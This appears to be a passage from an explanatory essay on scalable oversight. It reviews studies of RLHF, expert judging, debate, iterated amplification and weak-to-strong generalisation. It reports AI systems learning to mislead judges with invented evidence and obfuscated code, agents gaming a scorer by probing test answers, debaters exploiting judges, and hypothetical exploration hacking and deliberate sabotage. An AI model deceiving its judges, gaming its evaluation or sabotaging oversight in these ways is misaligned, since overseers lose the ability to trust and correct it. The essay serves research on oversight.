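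Similar effects appear elsewhere. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On one of the paper's benchmarks, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims and paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements. Lambert describes how, after an April 2025 update, OpenAI's GPT-4o told a user who felt like both "god" and a "prophet" that this was "incredibly powerful". Both cases support the third premise but not the second, because a careful reader can see what is wrong with the GPT-4o reply.

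### Judges before and after training

The best-known experiment on whether RLHF also makes work harder to judge is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which used small models with about 7 billion parameters. People judged a model's answers from before and after training without being told which version had produced each one. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 judges had the story and three minutes per question. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could run it and write their own tests. Judges earned more for correct decisions.

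For the story questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such stories and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest available tests, which resembled the tests people wrote in a pilot study.

| | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
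|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after training, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Careless mistakes alone wouldn't produce an error rate of 58.5%, which is worse than tossing a coin.

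The trained model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. In one example, its program passed all of the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's wrong program had passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so less effort doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on true correctness instead, it improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

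In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the story experiment. The training code cut stories of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model's input didn't include any of the story. When they ran the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

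They repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They tested only this setting and didn't repeat the study with human judges. For the programming task, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have rewarded dense, unreadable code.

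The 2024 experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but better evidence about what happens when a reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Without access to the story, the reward model could reward only how convincing an argument sounded, so the assistant learned to sound convincing. Human judges of superhuman work might be in a similar position. But the assistant in the experiment usually couldn't find the right answer either, whereas a superhuman system could.

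The repaired experiment also limits the third premise. Accuracy rose by 23 points even though the reward model was trained on general human preferences rather than known correct answers. Training favours whatever the judge approves, and when the judge has the relevant information, correct work may be the easiest way to win approval. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll still accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say products have shown this behaviour, but as a result of optimising for feedback from users, which differs from feedback from paid annotators.

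### When the answer key is wrong

People miss flaws even when nobody has trained a system to hide them. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Perry and others (2022) in which people overlooked security vulnerabilities introduced by AI coding assistants. They also describe a robot hand that learned to grasp an object from people's ratings. The raters saw only flat images, so the hand learned to move between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be grasping it but wasn't. Casper and colleagues class this second problem as tractable. With a second camera, the raters could have seen that the hand wasn't holding the object.

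In recent physics work, experts misjudged answers that were better than their own. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The researchers at first thought it had made errors on several others, but when they looked more closely and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. Each corrected solution matched the model's answer.

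Training on the original solutions would have pushed the model away from correct physics. Repeating the training wouldn't have helped, because the right answer would have been compared with the same wrong solution and marked wrong every time. This is label bias on a single question, and it can occur even when an expert's mistakes across many questions look random.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. It reviewed 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts. Its audit attributed 86 of 98 rejected questions to errors in the test, 4 to errors in grading and 8 to the model. With the faulty questions removed, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47% to 79%. Part of this rise was automatic, because the review removed questions on which the model was losing marks. In another expert-written test, on condensed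 matter physics, 30 of the 50 questions contained errors.

These findings only partly support the second premise. The first judgement was often wrong, but experts recognised the mistake once a disagreement between the model and the answer key prompted them to look again. If a model and an expert make the same mistake, nothing prompts a second look, so an audit that starts from rejected answers misses the errors they share.

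The remaining mistakes also become harder to see as models improve. Some of the weaker models in Chandra and colleagues' study made errors obvious to an expert, such as using five-dimensional formulas in a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5 made few errors, and those were subtle. In one case, it used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data specified in the question.

GPT-6 Astra produced its answers for less than $3 each on average, but if checking one such answer takes an expert a day, checking 10,000 training examples takes about 40 working years. Everyone who labels the training data may therefore miss a flaw that experts could find in a day.

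### Checking a proof without reading it

For some tasks, however, people can verify work that they could neither produce nor read. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. At ten seconds a line, one person would need more than 23 working years to read it.

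The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that it was correct. They maintain Lean's tools and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics. They had checked four things:

1. The statement is the right one. It was already part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
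3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem in the proof.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Two of the checking programs come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The checks also ran on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original couldn't interfere. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker took about 28 minutes. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

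People accepted a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis well before they understood it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a 265-page guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the proof appeared, the guide still relied on thirteen unproved intermediate claims. By then, Rubinstein's own computer checks had finished without an error.

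So the second premise is false for work with a precise statement and a mechanical way to check it. People still have to judge the statement, but it is usually far shorter than the proof and stays the same however capable the prover becomes. Lean can check a proof that no human could have found, whereas checking the physics calculations requires a result that somebody has already found. Chandra and colleagues call the answers verifiable because a program can compare them with that known result.

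The company could use the same method for part of its work. It might ask the assistant to prove that the shop never charges a customer twice for one order. A program that never charges anybody also satisfies this statement, so the company would have to add that every valid order leads to one charge, and then define a valid order. The checker can't detect a gap between the statement and what the company wants, and training on its verdict would favour programs that exploit that gap. Shapira and colleagues also treat a bias in an automatically checked reward as a failure of specification. For some goals, such as making code easy to maintain, the company may not be able to define what it wants at all.

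### Grading ordinary work by hand

People can still find many faults in today's AI systems on work that has no formal statement. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that they hold the models to the standards they expect of human work. This takes more effort than running an ordinary benchmark. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

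A follow-up in November covered six models, including two newer ones that led Epoch's general index of ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee. On research tasks, the models tended to settle for a first attempt, recycle existing ideas and overlook the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so they couldn't have replaced the human graders.

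The second premise does not yet seem to hold for these tasks, at least for the faults that matter most to Epoch. But its staff do this work themselves and were grading output worse than their own. The results don't show how well they would judge a research plan better than any they could write, and can't show how many faults they missed.

### Going back to the judge

When judges can recognise good work, a developer can correct training that has gone wrong by asking them again. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested this with a large language model in place of a human expert. They trained one smaller model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in AI alignment. An expert would be too slow to grade every attempt, so a reward model about as capable as the model being trained did most of the grading.

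Training against an unimproved reward model at first raised the expert's scores too, but within a few hundred steps they began to fall while the reward model's kept rising. This over-optimisation supports the third premise, because the writer had learned to produce what its weaker judge scored highly. Even when the researchers stopped training at the best point they could find, the story writer achieved only 8% of the improvement produced by training directly on the expert's scores, and the experiment planner achieved 39%.

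Their remedy was to repeat the following steps:

1. Train against the current reward model for a while.
2. Collect the expert's written comments and scores on the latest output.
3. Use them to update the reward model, then resume training.

Changing only the reward model's instructions gave the models at most about 35% of the possible improvement. Retraining the reward model instead let the story writer reach about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert gradings than direct training, and all of it with three times fewer. The experiment planner reached the full improvement with ten times fewer gradings.

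Written comments mattered a great deal. A reward model trained only on the expert's numerical scores broke down within 200 steps of every update, probably because it couldn't learn from a score alone what was wrong with a story. Timing mattered too, since Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse once it had happened.

This procedure applies DAgger's idea to judges, but it only brings the reward model closer to the expert. Ye and Benton measured success by the expert's own scores, so copying the expert's biases would have counted as improvement. Their expert was also considerably stronger than the models it graded, whereas a person judging a superhuman system would be weaker than the system. The result shows that a developer can repair errors in the reward model with little effort while the expert's judgement is sound, but it gives no way to repair that judgement.

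### Testing whether anyone understands the work

A company may not notice when its judges stop understanding what they approve. Approval rates won't reveal it, since judges who understand less may approve more. In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield proposed comprehension audits, which would test the judges directly.

An independent auditor picks an important piece of work, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. It may consist of hundreds of code changes made by AI. After studying it, the auditor questions the people responsible, who must explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. Bodkin and colleagues require three levels of understanding:

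- The team must understand the design, the behaviour of the code and the process that produced it in depth.
- They must be familiar with the main findings and the analysis behind them.
- They need only limited knowledge of why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can fully explain that.

Somebody on the team must understand each important aspect of the work, though no one person has to understand them all. If the team can't explain a piece of work, it must stop developing that work and hold back any release that depends on it until it can. After repeated failures, the team loses its permission to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

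Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving work without understanding it is meaningless. Their analysis of leading open-source AI projects found more code and fewer review comments per line. They know of no published safety scheme for advanced AI that makes proof of understanding a condition for continuing. They also expect the audits to change behaviour between meetings, citing 1996 experiments in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked it more carefully.

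The Riemann proof is an exception to their claim about approval, because its certificate gave people good reason to accept it without understanding most of it. The company's ordinary code has no certificate, so the audit replaces a judgement that may be worthless with a decision to stop.

A small random audit is likely to catch a widespread problem but not a rare one. If nobody understands 20% of the company's projects, ten random audits have an 89% chance of including at least one of those projects. If nobody understands one project in a thousand, the chance is only 1%. Understanding a project also doesn't guarantee that it works correctly. A team could explain the login page's design perfectly and still not know about its security flaw.

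The audits also limit how far the assistant can exceed its overseers. If the assistant designs a payment system that no engineer can learn to explain, the company can't use the system, however good it is. If the engineers learn the design from the assistant, their explanation may repeat the assistant's mistakes, and the auditor may find it as convincing as a correct one.

### Where the premises hold

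The first and third premises apply, with the qualifications above, whenever people's judgements provide the reward. Whether the second applies depends on the task, even within the same company.

| Task | How judges can find flaws | What training may favour if they miss some |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that the shop charges once per order | A program checks the proof, and people check the statement | Programs that satisfy a badly written statement |
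| Speed up the search routine | Time it and compare its results with those of the old routine | Routines that fail on searches nobody tried |
| Write a login page | Experts inspect it and try to break in | Pages with flaws too subtle for those experts |
| Plan the shop's software for the next ten years | Experts assess the reasoning, and the results arrive years later | Plans that sound convincing |

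Further down the table, the judges rely less on evidence that is independent of their own opinion. If the assistant submits a slow search routine, timing it will reveal that it is slow, whatever the engineers expected. A failed attempt to break into the login page is some evidence of security, but only against attacks the experts know. The ten-year plan offers hardly any independent evidence before the company has to act on it. By the time the results arrive, the developer may have trained several more versions of the assistant on the same experts' opinions.

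A piece of work can also change rows. The login page would move up if the company could state exactly what a secure page must do and have the assistant prove that the page does it. The search routine would move down if the old version were too slow to run on the searches that matter, because the engineers would have nothing to compare the new results with.

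## Methods for extending human judgement

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Several of them rely on people being able to judge parts of a task that they can't judge as a whole. No engineer at the company can tell whether a ten-year plan for the shop's software is good, for example, but an engineer may be able to tell whether one of its cost estimates is reasonable. Iterated amplification and debate use AI systems to help a person reach a better judgement. Weak-to-strong generalisation leaves the person's judgements as they are and relies on the trained system not to reproduce the mistakes in them.

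### Iterated amplification

Copying people tends to stop near human ability because the demonstrator never improves. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed giving the demonstrator a better assistant in every round:

1. A person receives a hard question and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current AI system answer the easier questions.
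3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The AI system trains to give that final answer directly, without the steps in between.
5. The cycle repeats with the improved system as the helper.

At first the system's answers are useless, so it learns only what the person could have answered alone. The person can then use its answers to work out slightly harder questions, which the system learns to answer next. If every question draws on two easier ones, ten rounds correspond to the work of about 1,000 people. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification and combines it with a safeguard in which the person also inspects the system during training, with the system's help.

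One of Christiano and colleagues' test problems amounts to tracking a card through repeated shuffles. The deck has 64 cards, and every shuffle rearranges the positions in the same way. Suppose the question is where the card in position 5 ends up after 13 shuffles. The decomposition uses the fact that 13 = 6 + 6 + 1:

- Ask the helper where a card in position 5 is after 6 shuffles. It answers 40.
- Ask where a card in position 40 is after 6 shuffles. It answers 22.
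- Look up where a single shuffle sends position 22. The table gives 9, which is the final answer.

In earlier rounds, the helper learned to answer three-shuffle questions from the table alone, and then six-shuffle questions by splitting them into 3 + 3, so nobody has to follow all 13 shuffles.

The system learned this and four similar problems almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 decisions from the decomposer per problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. A second model learned to imitate the decomposer and took over most of its work. But the decomposer was a short program, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up real problems this way.

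### How small errors grow

Let ε be the chance that the system makes a new mistake when it learns to answer a certain kind of question. A three-shuffle answer is then right with probability 1 − ε. A six-shuffle answer needs two correct three-shuffle answers and no new mistake, so it is right with probability (1 − ε)³. After d rounds, the accuracy is

(1 − ε)^(2^d − 1).

With ε = 0.01, this is 73% after five rounds, 28% after seven and almost zero after ten. For the system to be right 90% of the time after ten rounds, ε would have to be about 0.0001. Accuracy also fell with depth in Christiano and colleagues' shuffling experiment. At each depth, the person and helper together were slightly less accurate than the system alone was one level below, and the system was always less accurate than the pair it imitated.

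The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that every mistake ruins the final answer. A good decomposition can include checks. In another test problem, finding the shortest route through a network, the decomposer checks whether the helper's suggested first stop is next to the starting point. If the helper's answers don't fit together, the decomposer reports that it has no answer. If such checks let through only a tenth of new mistakes, accuracy after seven rounds rises from 28% to 88%, but the checks can only stop mistakes that the decomposer recognises.

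Christiano and colleagues give the realistic example of comparing two designs for a public transport system. As with the company's ten-year plan, a quick human judgement may be poor, and the results take years to arrive. The person comparing the designs could ask separate helpers about usefulness, cost and risk. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and maintenance splits again into categories that somebody can compare with existing systems.

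Christiano and colleagues argue that the decomposition doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one copy, their answer is still worth learning from. The copies can also work one after another. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite career concerns and office politics, which the copies don't have. The argument depends on people being able to coordinate the copies well enough to beat a single copy at every stage, which nobody had demonstrated on a task like this.

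### Debate

In iterated amplification, the person has to think of the right questions, whereas debate leaves that to an opposing AI system. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a judge decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. If one system defends a login page as secure, its rival can win by pointing to the line of code that lets an attacker in. An engineer who would never have found that line might be able to confirm the flaw once the rival points to it. Debate therefore challenges the premise that judges will miss some flaws no matter how much checking a developer pays for.

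An argument may still be too long for the judge to read. If every claim rests on ten smaller claims and the argument is six levels deep, the bottom level has a million claims. The debaters therefore pick one disputed claim at each level, and the judge rules only on the last. Buhl and colleagues compare this with Go, where one game between strong players is evidence of who is better even though it follows only one of many possible sequences of moves.

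The comparison fails if a debater can build an argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and in simple forms of debate it lets a dishonest debater force a draw. A newer design, prover–estimator debate, is meant to make obfuscation a losing strategy. One system breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other assigns each a probability. The design works only for questions whose answer doesn't change when those probabilities shift slightly.

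### Does debate improve the labels?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate as a source of reward labels in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic. They scored the judges separately on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approved everything would score badly.

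Debate helped three of the five pairs of models. The score rose by 14.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro debating and Gemini 3 Flash judging, and by 15.7 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5. A pair of Qwen models gained 14.0 points, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt. With the other two pairs, the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions. The three successful judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. If 400 of 1,000 solutions are wrong, that prevents training from rewarding 29 to 40 of them.

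Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checks what the critic says. In the pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when a critic was present. One of these judges worked through the problem in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but only 31% under debate. The study had only five pairs, so this explanation is still a hypothesis. One critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

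*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) measured the labels but did not train a system on them. It cites two other 2026 studies that trained systems through debate. Kenton and others found less reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward, than with ordinary AI feedback. Wells and others improved a model's mathematics, but their debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

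Carro and colleagues' experiments used 507 human judges. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about ten scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser arguing for one side, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. This group started ten points higher, so they had fewer mistakes to correct.

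An accuracy of 57.6% on questions with two possible answers is still far from reliable. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised it to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only about 28% of judgements were that confident. A developer who trained only on those would get more accurate labels, but for an easier set of questions.

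### A widening gap in ability

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well debate works as the supervised system grows more capable relative to its supervisor. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess and under which a side with a 400-point lead should win about ten times in eleven. They had language models debate questions and judge one another's debates, and fitted lines relating each model's general rating to its skill as a debater and as a judge.

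Engels and colleagues then considered a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every link must succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and four links that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed together only 66% of the time. With the best number of links and a total gap of 400 points, they put the success rate of debate at 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge who tossed a coin.

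The estimate extrapolates from simple debates between models available in early 2025, in which the judge couldn't see the source text, so it is weaker evidence about today's systems than Elasky and colleagues' direct measurements. On one set of questions, the fitted lines show judges improving as their general ability rose, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. A more capable judge might therefore keep its advantage against more capable debaters, but human judges don't become more capable with each new model.

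### When the person carries out a check wrongly

Most theoretical work on debate treats the human judgements at the bottom of the argument as correct by definition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow the person to make mistakes. A single AI system defends a claim, and the person runs a series of checks, rejecting the claim as soon as one fails. Let q be the most often that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c the least often that the person does the check correctly. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most

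1 − c(1 − q).

For n similar checks, the limit is the single-check limit raised to the power n. A true claim survives a check if the AI gives an adequate answer, with probability at least a, and the person checks that answer correctly, with probability at least c. It therefore survives all n checks with probability at least (ac)ⁿ.

One example is a person checking the claim that one large table of numbers is the product of two others. The person could multiply the two tables in full, which would expose any error if done perfectly, or use a random shortcut that takes far less work and catches a false claim at least half the time. Suppose the person carries out the full multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time and each shortcut correctly about 99% of the time.

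| | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random shortcuts | 3.3% | 91.1% |

If the company will tolerate 5% false acceptances and 10% false rejections, only the five shortcuts qualify. More checks aren't always better. With 20 shortcuts of the same reliability, about one in a million false claims would pass, but up to 31% of true claims would fail. The advantage of small checks also depends on how tiring each method is, which Zhang, Foster and Sedoc assumed rather than measured. When they halved the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication, that method qualified too.

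Random checks often miss a flaw that is in only one place. If a login page has to meet 200 requirements and fails one, a random check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the problem. Reducing the chance of missing it to 5% would take about 600 random checks, even if every check were accurate. In a debate, an opponent who knows where the flaw is can point the judge directly to it.

The guarantee also requires c to hold at every check, whatever happened in the earlier ones. If an engineer can't recognise a certain kind of flaw, c is zero for pages with that flaw, and the formula gives a probability of 1 that the page passes, however many checks follow. Small steps can be hard to judge for other reasons. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each person saw a single step of an argument. The participants caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of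 individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, worked out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate. They imagine an AI company using a somewhat superhuman system for its own AI research. The system works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and returns something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre. Every action is open to debate, and the developer keeps retraining the system on the results while it is in use. Before anyone relies on the paper, it has to pass several debates about whether it contains false claims.

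The argument that this arrangement is safe has four parts:

- Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
- When both play that well, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share ε of cases.
- Continued training keeps the share from rising during use.
- So few errors can't add up to unacceptable harm.

The main threat to the claim about good play is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. A debater might conceal a strong counterargument from people by never using it. Buhl and colleagues list ideas for detecting exploration hacking but say nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

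The claim about wrong answers requires that people, or a model trained to imitate their rulings, make few systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the argument to secure, even though they exclude questions about values. A debate can go wrong even when every ruling is correct. A debater might use the same word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part wouldn't notice. Some true conclusions, such as an experienced researcher's judgement about which experiment is worth running, may be hard to defend step by step.

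Continued training is the remedy from Christiano's low-stakes setting. For T decisions, where ρ is the most that one decision can cost and k is the retraining delay, Buhl and colleagues give the total loss as

O(ρk√T + ρεT).

The first term is Christiano's limit on the losses incurred in learning, and the second is the loss from errors that debate misses. Like the loss from a biased judge, the second term eventually outgrows the first, and faster retraining doesn't reduce it.

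The safety of the arrangement therefore depends on keeping the remaining errors harmless. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the system chooses its errors to do as much damage as possible. If it takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1% are bad, that is about ten bad actions. Sabotaging the research must then require clearly more than ten, and the reset is meant to stop the system from building on them in the next run. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

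### Weak-to-strong generalisation

A capable model may already have learned from earlier training what a secure login page looks like. Labels from a less capable teacher then only need to show that the teacher wants secure pages. If the teacher is right 80% of the time and the mistakes follow no pattern, "approve secure pages" is a simpler rule than one that reproduces every mistake. The student model may therefore outperform its teacher, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation. This effect challenges the premise that training reinforces whatever the judges approve.

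Researchers study it by letting a small model stand in for people. They train a strong model on the small model's labels and compare it with a copy trained on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score).

A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as a student trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and a student trained on correct labels scores 90%, a PGR of 0.23 corresponds to a score of 67% and a PGR of 0.97 to 89%.

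Those two PGRs come from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, done partly in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then spent five days looking for new methods, which cost about $18,000. The best method they found reached 0.97.

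One of the agents' other methods, which scored 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example and combines its label with the student's prediction. Suppose the teacher labels answer A as better and is right 60% of the time on similar examples, while the untrained student gives A a 20% chance of being better. The combined odds for A are (0.6/0.4) × (0.2/0.8) = 0.375, or a probability of 27%, so the student trains on a label that favours B. After training, the method repeats the calculation with the student's improved prediction.

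The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could pick methods and random seeds that happened to suit the test. Some agents worked out the correct answers to individual test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the researchers detected and disqualified hacks such as skipping the teacher.

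Results on new tasks are a better guide. The researchers tested the two best methods on judging solutions to mathematics and coding problems, adjusting the methods' settings but not their design. According to Anthropic, the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where it still did twice as well as the human-tuned methods. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. This method relied heavily on the student's judgements before training, which were much less accurate for code.

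In a trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the score rose by only half a point, which could have been due to chance. The trial used the method that had scored 0.78, not the one that had scored 0.97, according to Wen, Qiu and colleagues, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective. The researchers blame the way they obtained the model's own opinions, which were too weak to correct many labels, and think a better way of asking might help.

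### Does a small model make mistakes like a person's?

The results apply to human supervision only if a small model's mistakes resemble a person's. A half-billion-parameter model is often wrong because it can't follow the question, and such mistakes may have no consistent pattern for a stronger model to learn. People's mistakes can be much more systematic. If engineers approve insecure pages whenever the comments are tidy, "approve pages that are secure or have tidy comments" fits their labels better than "approve secure pages". A stronger model can learn that rule more easily. It is also trained on a great deal of human writing, which may help it predict human biases.

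Carro and colleagues found that people and weaker models can respond differently as supervisors. Debate helped their human judges but had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% and that of the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When three copies of one model discussed a debate, a judge who alone had the right answer switched to the wrong one 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one 18% of the time. In groups of different models, those numbers were reversed. Results from one kind of supervisor may therefore not apply to another.

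The chat task is also limited because much of its data comes from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of human ratings. A PGR near 1 there means that the student did about as well as one trained on people's own preferences. If the raters shared a bias, the test would count that bias as correct. The mathematics and coding tasks avoid this problem because their answers don't depend on anyone's opinion, but there too the teacher was a small model. The test most like the company's case would need labels from people whose systematic mistakes the researchers could identify independently.

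GPT-6 Astra was sometimes right when it disagreed with experts' solutions to physics problems, so a system that learned partly from people need not inherit all their mistakes. But developers don't train such models on human labels alone, and the physics results can't isolate the effect of those labels.

### What people still have to supply

When Christiano and Amodei announced iterated amplification for OpenAI, they pointed out that it shares an aim with debate. Both methods use indirect human supervision to try to train systems for tasks that people can neither perform nor judge directly. Both still depend on human judgement, but at different points.

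| Method | What people supply | How a shared human bias gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Ways to split questions and combine answers | It can affect every level of the split |
| Debate | A ruling on the last disputed claim | Debaters can steer towards claims that people misjudge |
| Repeated small checks | Correct execution of each check | The same flaw can pass every check |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Labels that point towards the intended task | The student can learn the bias along with the task |

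A natural objection is that these methods still rely on human judgement, just at a different stage. The engineer who couldn't judge the ten-year plan now has to judge its parts, decide which parts matter and weigh them against one another. If the engineer's judgement is unsound, a longer procedure built on it may make the result look more trustworthy without improving it.

Defenders can accept that these methods still rely on human judgement and reply that it is useful to move that reliance to smaller questions. An engineer is more likely to be right about one line of code than about a whole system, and the developer can measure how often the engineer is right. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can compare people's rulings with known answers. Some of the reliance is also desirable. In the public transport example, somebody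 has to decide how much disruption a faster route is worth, and Christiano and colleagues want the system to learn such value judgements from the people who make them.

The reply is convincing when smaller questions reduce people's errors or make them independent, but it is weaker when the same bias affects every part. Suppose engineers overestimate by 10% whenever they predict growth, and a ten-year plan multiplies four of their predictions. Each estimate looks reasonable, but the result is 46% too high. Rulings on mathematics wouldn't reveal this bias either, and Buhl and colleagues warn that accuracy there may not carry over to questions without known answers. They suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. That would help if the debaters used the power honestly, but a debater who can recognise such questions could also steer the debate towards them.
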